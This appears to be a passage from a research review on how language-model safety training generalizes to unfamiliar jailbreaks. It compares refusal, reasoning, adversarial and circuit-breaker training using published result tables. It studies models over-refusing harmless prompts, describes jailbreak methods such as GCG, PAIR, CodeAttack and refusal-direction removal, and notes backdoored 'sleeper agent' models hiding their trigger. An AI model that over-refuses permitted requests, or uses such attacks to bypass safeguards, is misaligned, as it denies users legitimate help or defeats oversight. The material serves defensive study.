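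Saving copies at successive stages of training takes less compute, but copies from a single run share its quirks. The closest existing example is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). It trains a predictor on one test of misaligned behaviour and checks it against a second test with different prompts and a different judge. Across 468 held-out stages of training, the predictions matched the drop in safety on the second test well (R² = 0.83). This suggests that scores on the two tests move together during fine-tuning, but the predictor uses the model's internal states as input, so the result isn't a fit between two sets of safety scores.

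Varying model size is riskier because it also changes capability. *aiXamine* (2026) found that safety generally rises with size but levels off beyond about 4 billion parameters. If ID and OOD scores level off at different sizes, a straight line fitted to small and large models together will give misleading predictions. A safety team would have to check that changing model size moves models along the same line as changing the amount of training data, as it did on CIFAR-10. If it doesn't, the team would need separate baselines.

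Some papers already contain some of the data needed for a baseline. *SafeSwitch* (2025) trains an extra component that steers a model towards refusal, using the SORRY-Bench data, the TrustLLM data, both or neither. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on SORRY-Bench alone cut what appears to be the rate of unsafe answers from 73% to 25% on SORRY-Bench, but only from 28% to 26% on TrustLLM. Training on both brought the rates down to 11% and 9%. Four versions of a model aren't enough to fit a trend, particularly when the choice of training data changes which test is ID. Training on ten different amounts of SORRY-Bench data would have been far more useful for this purpose than adding a second dataset.

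Researchers also need to decide which models count as "ordinary", because a language model with no safety training may refuse so little that it gives only a point at the bottom of the plot. Plain refusal training is a sensible baseline for adversarial training. Refusal training itself is harder to judge this way, and the practical question is usually whether one version of it is more robust than the simplest version at the same in-distribution score.

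Few existing benchmarks include suitable pairs of tests. None of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued was designed mainly to test robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when a task is reworded. Only one explicitly measures over-refusal.

### When nobody knows what is OOD

Outsiders may not know what a released model's safety training covered, which can also distort ρ. A public benchmark may have been online for years, so its prompts, or close imitations of them, could be in the training data even if the developer didn't intend to train on them.

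Suppose a model has an ID safe rate of 90%, so the invented baseline predicts an OOD rate of 68.1%. Unknown to the researchers, its developer trained it on prompts like 40% of those in the OOD test. If it handles these as well as the ID prompts and performs as the baseline predicts on the rest, its OOD score will be about 77% (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 68.1%). It will seem to have almost 9 points of effective robustness, all of which come from training on similar prompts. If the comparison models were also trained on such prompts, the baseline will be too high and may hide a real gain.

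Unknown training data also makes failures hard to explain. Most models in PropensityBench did worse in cybersecurity and self-proliferation, where an agent copies itself or gathers resources, than in biology and chemistry. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that safety training may not have covered self-proliferation, which would make those scenarios OOD. For cybersecurity, they suggest that models have learned so much about software that they easily find the forbidden shortcut. Both explanations are plausible, but testing either would require knowing what was in the training data.

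Even a developer with full access to the data can be unsure whether a test is OOD. Jagadeesh and colleagues raise this question about a training experiment in the same paper as their correlation analysis. The tests had different prompts, formats and graders from the training data, but a test for deception and a test for cheating on programming tasks may both depend on a general tendency towards honesty, which the training had rewarded directly.

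Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by doing the safety training themselves, as Feng and colleagues did for monitors. For a released model, the best substitute is a set of prompts written after its release and kept private. The model can't have trained on those prompts, though it may have trained on the same trick worded differently.

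## Refusal training

Two refusal-trained models with the same ID score can be compared for effective robustness without a fitted baseline. Any baseline predicts the same OOD score for both, so the difference between their actual OOD scores equals the difference in their effective robustness.

### What the loss rewards

Each training pair joins a harmful request, x, to a refusal, y, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss

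L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the refusal, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the request and the tokens before it. The dataset also pairs ordinary requests with helpful answers, and the same loss applies to those.

Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so the first token largely determines whether the model refuses. Suppose a half-trained model gives the first token of a ten-token refusal a probability of 50% and every later token 99%. The first token adds 0.69 to the loss, and the other nine together add 0.09. Training therefore mostly teaches the model when to begin a refusal. To learn this, the model needs a feature that separates the harmful requests in the training set from the ordinary ones. It could use the user's purpose, but an alarming word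 or a blunt "how to" may separate them nearly as well and give almost as low a loss.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied how the first token of refusals affects the internal states of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Many models have a "refusal direction" in their internal states that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing it suppresses refusals but leaves most other abilities intact. In OLMo-2 1B, the loss on the first token of the refusals largely explained this direction. Repetitive openings concentrated refusal in a few dimensions, and more varied openings could make refusal harder to remove.

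A feature that is too broad lowers the loss on harmful requests but also triggers refusals of harmless ones. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals generalize across harmful requests because they resemble one another. The paper's refusal-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

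*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which refusal training on only political prompts cut Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers on a broader set of harmful prompts from 26.3% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%, so much of the out-of-distribution gain probably came from refusing almost anything that looked sensitive.

### Mismatched generalization

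The best-known account of why refusals fail on unfamiliar prompts is *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. The first is competing objectives, where a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its safety training. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far wider range of inputs than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form well enough to answer it without connecting it to the requests it learned to refuse. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) describes this second cause as a distribution shift between the safety prompts used in training and those at test time.

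The account explains why out-of-distribution scores can be low, but it doesn't predict how low they should be for a given in-distribution score or whether more refusal examples would raise them.

### Two amounts of refusal data

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each of two training sets. The large set, described at the start, has 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones, and the small set has 800 and 2,500. The ID test was 200 plain harmful requests, and the four OOD tests were published sets of jailbreak prompts. The table shows safe rates, which are calculated from the team's attack success rates.

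| Test | Prompts | 8B, small set | 8B, large set | 70B, small set | 70B, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (ID) | 200 | 92.5% | 96.5% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 200 | 68.5% | 54.5% | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| Self Cipher | 200 | 50.0% | 42.0% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Past Tense | 100 | 34.0% | 50.0% | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Persuasive Attack | 50 | 16.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% | 28.0% |

Training on 800 refusals was enough for a good ID score, but no OOD score came close to it. The extra data did not move the models up a linear trend, since that would have raised every OOD score along with the ID score. For the 8B model, only the Past Tense score rose, and the average of the four OOD scores fell from 42% to 39%. For the 70B model, the average rose from 23% to 31%, but the Jailbreak Chat score fell by 15 points.

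Some of these changes are small, such as the 8B model's drop of four prompts on Persuasive Attack. But its drop of 28 prompts out of 200 on Jailbreak Chat is hard to attribute to the choice of prompts, so the models didn't follow one common trend. Both models behaved roughly as the image results would suggest only on Past Tense, the most natural of the four shifts.

The large set also had 12 times as many ordinary examples as the small one and six times as many harmful requests. The 8B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose from 8% to 63%. A model that gets much better at following instructions may also get better at following a jailbreak's instructions, which would be a case of competing objectives. A study would have to hold the ordinary examples fixed to isolate the effect of refusal data.

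With the large set, the 70B model was safer than the 8B model on plain requests but far less safe on Self Cipher, where it scored 5.5% against the 8B model's 42%. Mismatched generalization would explain this if the larger model handles unusual formats better. But the models differed in more than size, because the team updated all of the 8B model's weights and only a small set of added weights in the 70B model.

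Chance differences between training runs may matter too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training recipe can refuse different prompts. The table has only one score per condition, so it can't rule out an effect of chance.

### Safe answers the model rarely gives

Wang and colleagues next tested whether the model was capable of answering safely when it had failed to. Their main tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They then sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and scored only the best one. With 128 samples, attack success fell by an average of 60% on the OOD tests. With 64 samples, the attack success rate for the 8B model with the large training set fell from 45.5% to 5% on Jailbreak Chat and from 92% to 32% on Persuasive Attack.

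This shows that the model can often produce a safe answer to a prompt that it normally answers harmfully. Wang and colleagues conclude that it has enough knowledge about safety from pretraining, and that refusal training fails to bring this knowledge out consistently. The first half of that conclusion is a little generous. If a model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the chance of at least one safe answer in N samples is

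1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model gives safe answers only 2% of the time, the chance of at least one safe answer in 128 samples is about 92%, so a model that is harmful 49 times out of 50 would usually pass. Some of the safe answers could be safe only because they are garbled or off topic. Running the same test on the pretrained model, before refusal training, would show how many safe answers occur by chance.

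The models' internal states offer some separate support. Wang and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, and plain harmful requests sat apart from ordinary ones, while the OOD attacks were mixed in with the ordinary requests. They connect this to the older theory that bounds OOD error, with the distance measured between internal states:

test error ≤ training error + distance between the two sets of internal states + a constant

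More refusal data can shrink the training error and still leave the distance large, though the bound is only an upper limit.

Choosing the best of 128 answers is a way to study a model and wouldn't work as a defence by itself. It takes up to 128 times as much computing and needs a judge that can recognise the safe answer. A developer with a reliable judge could instead use it to block harmful answers. Repeated sampling also helps attackers, who need only one harmful answer. A model that is safe 98% of the time on a given prompt has about a 92% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 128 tries.

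A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a judge in picking the safest of several answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, sampled eight answers at a time from small models that had learned to reason about safety. Choosing the answer in which the model was most confident raised attack success by 46% to 87% on three benchmarks. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% when they instead chose the answer whose internal state was least like that of the original model before safety training. This method also lowered scores on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%.

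### Reasoning before the answer

If short stock refusals make it easy for models to learn shortcuts, training on longer responses might make it harder. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested a simple version of this idea by training models on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. Models trained only on the reasons refused the fewest harmless requests at every safety dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

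Wang and colleagues trained models to reason about each request before answering:

1. They put written guidelines in front of each harmful request. These ask for step-by-step reasoning, regular reflection, a safety score between 0 and 1, and a final check of the answer against that score.
2. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning and the refusal.
3. Two other models threw out examples that ignored the guidelines or failed to refuse.
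4. The team deleted the guidelines and trained the model to produce the reasoning and refusal from the request alone.

For three base models, their results contain a reasoning-trained version and a refusal-trained version with similar ID scores. The table gives their safe rates.

| Base model | Training target | Harmful requests in training | ID | Jailbreak Chat | Self Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
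| Gemma-2-9B | Refusal | 5,000 | 91.5% | 33.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reasoning | 5,000 | 92.5% | 81.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | Refusal | 5,000 | 98.0% | 46.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Reasoning | 800 | 96.5% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Refusal | 5,000 | 98.5% | 30.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reasoning | 800 | 96.0% | 89.0% | 81.5% |

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama comparisons are the clearest signs of effective robustness from refusal training. The two Gemma models differ by 1 point in ID score. Even on a steep logit line with a slope of 2, that would explain at most 7 points of OOD difference, and the actual differences are 47.5 and 84 points. The reasoning versions of Qwen and Llama have lower ID scores than the refusal versions, so any upward-sloping baseline would predict that they also have lower OOD scores.

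The advantage nearly disappears on the other two attacks. For the 70B pair in the table, the reasoning version had a safe rate of 63% on Past Tense, against 60% for plain refusals, and 36% on Persuasive Attack, against 28%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. With the large training set, the reasoning version did better, at 81% on Past Tense and 62% on Persuasive Attack, but its in-distribution score was then 100%, which makes a fair comparison harder.

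An ablation that removed parts of the guidelines helps explain the uneven gains. Reasoning steps alone cut attack success against an 8B model from 50% to 2.5% on Self Cipher, but only from 31.5% to 30% on Jailbreak Chat. Adding reflection lowered the Jailbreak Chat figure to 11%, and adding the final check lowered it to 4.5%. In one example, a model without the final check gave its own draft a safety score of 0.0 but still produced the harmful answer. Recognising a harmful answer and withholding it seem to be separate skills.

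On PAIR, a test where a second model searches for successful attacks, the 70B model's attack success rate was 94% with plain refusals and 58% with reasoning. After the team studied the successful attacks and placed a new guideline about them before each prompt, the rate fell to 84% with plain refusals and 4% with reasoning. This result is useful for a developer who can update a guideline quickly, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks because the team had already seen the failures that the guideline addresses.

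Over-refusal could account for some of the gains. Wang and colleagues tested coding, mathematics and tool use, where the reasoning models did slightly better on average, but these tests don't include innocent requests that look dangerous. Some other methods did better than reasoning on the two stubborn attacks. Versions of Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training or circuit breakers, which both act on a model's internal states, had attack success rates of 2% to 4%, compared with 6% and 26% for reasoning.

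### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had introduced a similar method for its o-series reasoning models a few months earlier, in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). The method starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The developers insert the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy into each prompt and collect reasoning that refers to it. They then remove the policy text and fine-tune the model on what remains, so it has to recall the policy by itself. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a second model, with access to the policy, rates highly.

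OpenAI reports strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios. It also reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models while refusing fewer harmless requests, so its resistance is unlikely to come from refusing more requests overall. But o1 was also more capable than GPT-4o, and the comparison doesn't match models on in-distribution safety, so it can't separate the effect of the training method from everything else that changed.

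The method may transfer imperfectly to small models. Pathmanathan and Huang used reasoning from larger open models to train six smaller ones. The trained models' first answers were sometimes unsafe, but for a significant share of those prompts, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the original model would have written. The old behaviour seems to persist after training and sometimes reappear, and reinforcement learning didn't remove the problem.

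*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports an experiment with more closely matched training, and its results are less favorable to reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones, with or without reasoning. They also trained models with ORPO, using a different set of 11,179 prompts because ORPO, like direct preference optimization, needs a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt. The table shows attack success on two jailbreak benchmarks and the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts. Lower is better for all three measures.

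| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
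| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Reasoning greatly improved StrongREJECT results for two of the models and reduced over-refusal for all three, but it barely changed WildJailbreak results for Llama and Qwen. Wang and colleagues got similarly uneven results, so the benefit of reasoning probably depends on the attack. Their guidelines required a final check, which mattered a great deal in the ablation.

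Neither benchmark is an in-distribution test for this training data, so the table can't show effective robustness. Qwen with reasoning and Qwen with ORPO come closest to a matched pair. Their StrongREJECT scores are almost equal, but the ORPO version let through about half as many WildJailbreak attacks and refused somewhat more harmless prompts.

### Refusal inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues also found that, in all three models, plain fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions more like each other than like the one from reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the signal along the refusal direction peaked in particular layers after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning training. The training target therefore changes how a model refuses as well as how often it refuses.

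Examining how refusal is laid out inside a model is not yet a reliable substitute for an OOD test. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) argues, roughly, that refusal is more robust when it is spread through a network. It finds that refusal in current models depends on a single dominant feature, and trains models to develop several independent refusal directions that a jailbreak can't suppress all at once. But in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the reasoning models had the more gradual signal and still let through more WildJailbreak attacks than the ORPO models.

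### Safe completions

A refusal-trained model has to decide whether to answer from the request alone, and many requests don't reveal what the user wants. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed the target for GPT-5. The training judges the answer instead of the request, and the model may answer fully, give only safe general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning each answer earns the reward

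r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a detailed harmful answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. The model gains little by refusing whenever it sees an alarming word.

To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They graded each version's four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On openly malicious prompts, the two versions were about equally safe. On dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, the safe-completion version was safer. It was also more helpful, and on malicious prompts the difference was more than one point on a four-point scale. Its failures tended to be less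 severe.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

This result is better read as an improvement on dual-use requests, which refusal training handled badly, than as a gain in effective robustness. The malicious and dual-use prompts aren't a matched pair of ID and OOD tests, because they all came from ordinary ChatGPT use and safe-completion training deals with dual-use requests directly. The result is still valuable evidence against the worry that over-refusal explains the gain in safety, because the answers also became more helpful.

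Safe completions also affect how researchers should score tests. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna gave harmful answers to 2.7% of direct harmful requests but explicitly refused only 46%. Counting only explicit refusals as safe would have put its safe rate at 46% instead of 97.3%.

### Natural rewordings

Jailbreaks are a severe test, and most users never write one. Addepalli and colleagues measured how models respond to ordinary questions close to a harmful request. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and prepared about 1,000 paraphrases and 1,000 related questions for each. The related questions were more varied and often more specific. The team calls these prompts in-distribution because they resemble natural text, but they are mildly out-of-distribution for a model whose safety training included only the original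 requests.

GPT-4o answered none of the 100 original requests harmfully, but for 89 of them, at least one of about 1,000 related questions drew a harmful answer. On average, though, only 36 of the 1,000 questions did so, a safe rate of about 96%. The table converts the team's averages for six models into safe rates per question.

| Model | Original requests | Paraphrases | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
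| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 89% | 81.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71% | 73.6% | 87.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 64.3% | 90.5% |

Safe rates on paraphrases closely follow those on the original requests, as expected for a mild, natural shift. The relation is looser and flatter for the related questions. The weaker models did better on these than on the original requests, probably because many of the questions differ enough from the requests to have a harmless answer. Six models are too few to establish a trend, especially when three of them have a perfect score on the original requests. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that those three had trained on those requests.

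A patient attacker cares whether any of 1,000 questions works, but the per-question rate is the better measure for effective robustness because it doesn't depend on the number of tries.

### Distance from the training examples

Prompts differ from the training data by degrees, but the labels ID and OOD divide them into two groups. Addepalli and colleagues measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, attack success fell as they required the questions to be more similar to the original request, but was still near 80% at a cosine similarity of 0.7. A stricter requirement also leaves fewer questions to try, which by itself would lower the chance that any of them succeeds.

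Paul Wang (2026) describes a more direct experiment in *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*. Wang fine-tunes three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on subsets of WildJailbreak, a dataset of more than 80,000 examples. He selects 47 prompts with many close neighbours in the dataset and tests refusals on 2,999 prompts at varied distances from the fine-tuning examples. Repeating the experiment with several training methods could show whether one of them extends refusals further from the examples or only raises the refusal rate close to them. In the second case, the model would have a good in-distribution score but little out-of-distribution benefit.

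Wang measures distance in the model's own embeddings, but a jailbreak may work because the model represents it much like a harmless request. This distance may then predict refusals well without measuring how unfamiliar the request would look to a person. Also measuring distance with an independent embedding model would help distinguish unfamiliarity to the model from unfamiliarity to a person.

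## Adversarial training

Refusal training uses an existing collection of harmful requests, so a model may learn nothing about disguises missing from it. Adversarial training searches for changes that make the current model fail, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Models usually become resistant to the kinds of attack they trained on, so the relevant evidence is how they handle other kinds.

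### The min-max objective

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, measure how strongly a model prefers refusing a harmful request x to answering it:

z(x) = log [P(refusal | x) / P(harmful answer | x)]

The attacker looks for a change δ that lowers z as far as possible, and the developer adjusts the weights θ to keep z high even then:

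max over θ of the average, over requests x, of [min over δ in T(x) of z(x + δ)]

T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as every vector up to a certain length. Most papers write the objective with a loss in place of z, which swaps the maximum and the minimum and gives the method its usual name, min-max. In practice, training alternates between searching for a damaging δ with the weights fixed and updating the weights so that the model refuses even when δ is applied.

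The objective covers only attacks inside T(x), so any robustness to other attacks has to come from generalization.

The change can enter the model at three points:

- **The prompt text.** A method called R2D2 trains on suffixes found by GCG, an attack that swaps tokens in a string of gibberish until the model complies. Text can't change by tiny amounts, so the search is slow. By Yu and colleagues' count, R2D2 needs 2,566 forward passes through the model for each one in refusal training.
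- **The embeddings**, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) can follow the gradient directly here, and needs 11 forward passes.
- **The hidden activations**, which are the internal states that each layer passes to the next.

A search through prompts can miss the trigger for a model's bad behaviour. In an early experiment, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then found prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the trigger, and trained the models against those. The models stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still did so when the trigger appeared. Adversarial training had taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, so their good scores on the training attacks were misleading.

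### Changing the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for failures in the activations, without needing a prompt that causes them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version, which uses a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ:

1. The first part of the model, f, turns the request into activations f(x).
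2. The attacker searches for a δ that makes the rest of the model, g, likely to produce ỹ from f(x) + δ. It takes small steps along the gradient and shortens δ whenever it exceeds a set length.
3. The developer updates the weights so that the model produces y with δ still in place.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the method of Yu and colleagues, replaces the search with a direction that is cheap to calculate. At each layer, the refusal feature r is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Removing it from an activation h gives

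h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Every four training steps, the team recalculates r from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They remove it on some of the passes through harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. This takes only 1.5 times as many forward passes as refusal training.

Yu and colleagues chose this direction because four common attacks all push activations roughly the opposite way to r. When they restored the feature to its usual value, most of the successful attacks stopped working. They also argue that removing the feature is close to the worst possible change, because in the later layers it ranked near the top against 99 random directions. That evidence is weaker, since random directions in such a large space rarely have much effect, and the comparison doesn't rule out a much worse direction.

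The table shows safe rates for three versions of Gemma-7B. PAIR uses a second model to revise a prompt after each refusal, and AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutation and selection.

| Test | In ReFAT's training? | Refusal training | CAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Yes | 94.9% | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Refusal feature removed | Yes | 55.8% | 35.6% | 81.2% |
| GCG | No | 45.3% | 85.1% | 88.4% |
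| PAIR | No | 70.5% | 85.2% | 91.3% |
| AutoDAN | No | 88.2% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | No | 90.1% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Similar prompts | 11.6% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

This is some of the best evidence that safety training can produce effective robustness. The plain scores are almost equal, yet ReFAT is 43 points safer than refusal training against GCG and 21 points safer against PAIR. Over-refusal can't explain the difference, because it is about the same for all three models. With Llama-3-8B, ReFAT has a lower plain score than refusal training (92.4% vs. 95.1%) but a higher score against GCG (86.7% vs. 71.7%).

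The gain depends on the attack, much as adversarially trained image models beat the baseline on some shifts and not on others. ReFAT and refusal training tied against human-written jailbreaks. The attacks also weren't entirely new to the researchers, who had studied the same four attacks to choose what to train on. When GCG succeeded against the ReFAT version of Llama, it had often pushed the model into another language or very colloquial English, whereas r was calculated from requests in standard English.

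Only ReFAT removes the refusal feature during training, so some of its advantage may come from an extra source of training data, as with CLIP and ImageNet. That would change the explanation for the gain, but a developer choosing between two models with the same plain score should still prefer the one trained with ReFAT.

### Circuit breakers and DeepRefusal

Circuit breakers also work on the activations, but involve no attacker. The method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), called representation rerouting, trains a copy of a model while keeping the original for comparison:

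1. Both models read harmful requests with harmful answers. The loss is max(0, cos(h, h′)), where h is the original's activation and h′ the copy's. It reaches zero once the two are at right angles, so the copy stops representing harmful material in the way that let the original continue.
2. Both models read ordinary conversations and refusals. Here the loss is the distance ‖h − h′‖, which keeps the copy's behaviour unchanged.
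3. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses.

Since the training uses no jailbreaks, every jailbreak is new to the model, but the harmful content may not be. The paper reports that the choice of training data influences which kinds of harmful input trigger the circuit breakers, so a new kind of harmful content could be a harder test than a new jailbreak.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, compared circuit breakers with their own method, DeepRefusal. DeepRefusal calculates one refusal direction in advance and removes it from randomly chosen activations during fine-tuning. It picks each layer with probability p, then each position within that layer with probability p, so at the recommended p of 0.5 each activation loses the direction about a quarter of the time. The training also follows some requests with the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer,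 to teach the model to refuse even after it has started to comply.

The table shows safe rates for Llama-3-8B. CodeAttack hides a request inside a programming task.

| Test | In DeepRefusal's training? | Refusal training | LAT | Circuit breakers | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Yes | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Harmful opening supplied | Yes | 17.3% | 100% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
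| Refusal direction removed | Yes | 16.5% | 9.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | No | 97.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| CodeAttack | No | 41.2% | 50.8% | 54.3% | 99.8% |
| GCG | No | 38.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | Similar prompts | 39.5% | 28.5% | 16.5% | 29.0% |

DeepRefusal's results on held-out attacks are excellent for this model, but the plain scores are too close to 100% to show how well matched the models are. The ReFAT comparison is easier to interpret because its plain scores are near 95%.

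The result also depends on the base model. With Mistral-7B, refusal training and DeepRefusal both scored 100% on plain requests but only 22.5% and 26.5%, respectively, on CodeAttack, where circuit breakers scored 84.6%. With Llama-2-7B, refusal training alone scored 99.6% on CodeAttack, so DeepRefusal had almost no room to improve on it.

Over-refusal explains little of DeepRefusal's gain on Llama-3-8B. A model given plain refusal training refused harmless prompts more often than DeepRefusal did, yet was still far less safe on CodeAttack and GCG. Varying p tests this more directly. As p rose from 0 to 0.3, the CodeAttack safe rate rose from 53.3% to 99.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 20% to 23.5%. Raising p from 0.5 to 1 barely improved safety but increased those refusals from 28.5% to 49.5%. However, the harmless test prompts come from XSTest and OR-Bench, which also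 supplied 500 of the training examples, so over-refusal may be worse on other prompts.

The safe rate is also a poor measure of answer quality. According to Xie and colleagues, models with circuit breakers tend to answer harmful requests with gibberish, which is safe but unhelpful. They also report that circuit breakers cut Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics from 75.4% to 42.8%. The 42.8% figure is doubtful, because they report identical mathematics and general knowledge scores for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with circuit breakers. These scores are close to the original Mistral's, so they were probably copied into the Llama row by mistake.

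### An attacker that learns its own rewrites

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, return to attacks in plain text, but train a language model to invent them. The attacker is a 14-billion-parameter model that rewrites harmful requests without seeing any examples of jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning gives it the reward

R = b × i

where b is zero if the target refuses and otherwise measures how specific and convincing its answer is, and i measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. Multiplying the two stops the attacker from earning a reward by turning the request into a harmless one.

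The team then trained the defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two stages. The first used reinforcement learning on about 800 original requests and 800 successful rewrites, and rewarded the defender for refusing, especially when it explained why. After this stage it refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. In the second stage, the team sampled several answers to each rewrite, kept the best refusals, and fine-tuned the defender on these and on ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset.

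The team tested the defender on five types of attack it had not trained on. As a control, they trained a second defender in the same way on prompts from PAIR. The table gives safety scores from 0 to 1, which are one minus the published harm score, averaged over two sets of 100 requests. TAP searches a tree of possible prompts, and PAP uses persuasion techniques.

| Attack | Original model | Trained on CHASE rewrites | Trained on PAIR prompts |
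|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.86 (in training) |
| TAP | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| AutoDAN | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| PAP | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Translation into rare languages | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Training on PAIR prompts helped greatly against PAIR but only a little against other attacks, while training on CHASE rewrites helped against four of the five attacks. The training procedure was the same, so the difference came from the source of the attacks, much as it came from the source of the images for CLIP. We can't calculate the finished defender's effective robustness without its in-distribution score on new CHASE rewrites.

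Over-refusal is a serious concern here. The team reports that the defender refused none of 100 ordinary Alpaca prompts, but Alpaca also supplied its harmless training data, and few such prompts look dangerous. Its results on XSTest's harmless prompts were much worse:

| Type of harmless prompt | Refused |
|---|---|
| Definitions | 24% |
| Historical events | 32% |
| Figurative language | 76% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 84% |
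| Games and fiction | 92% |
| All 250 harmless prompts | 55.6% |

On the five held-out attacks, the defender refused an average of 51.5% of prompts, compared with 33% for the original model. It refused the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in XSTest about as often as actual attacks. We can't calculate how much of the improvement on held-out attacks this over-refusal explains, because the paper gives no XSTest score for the original model.

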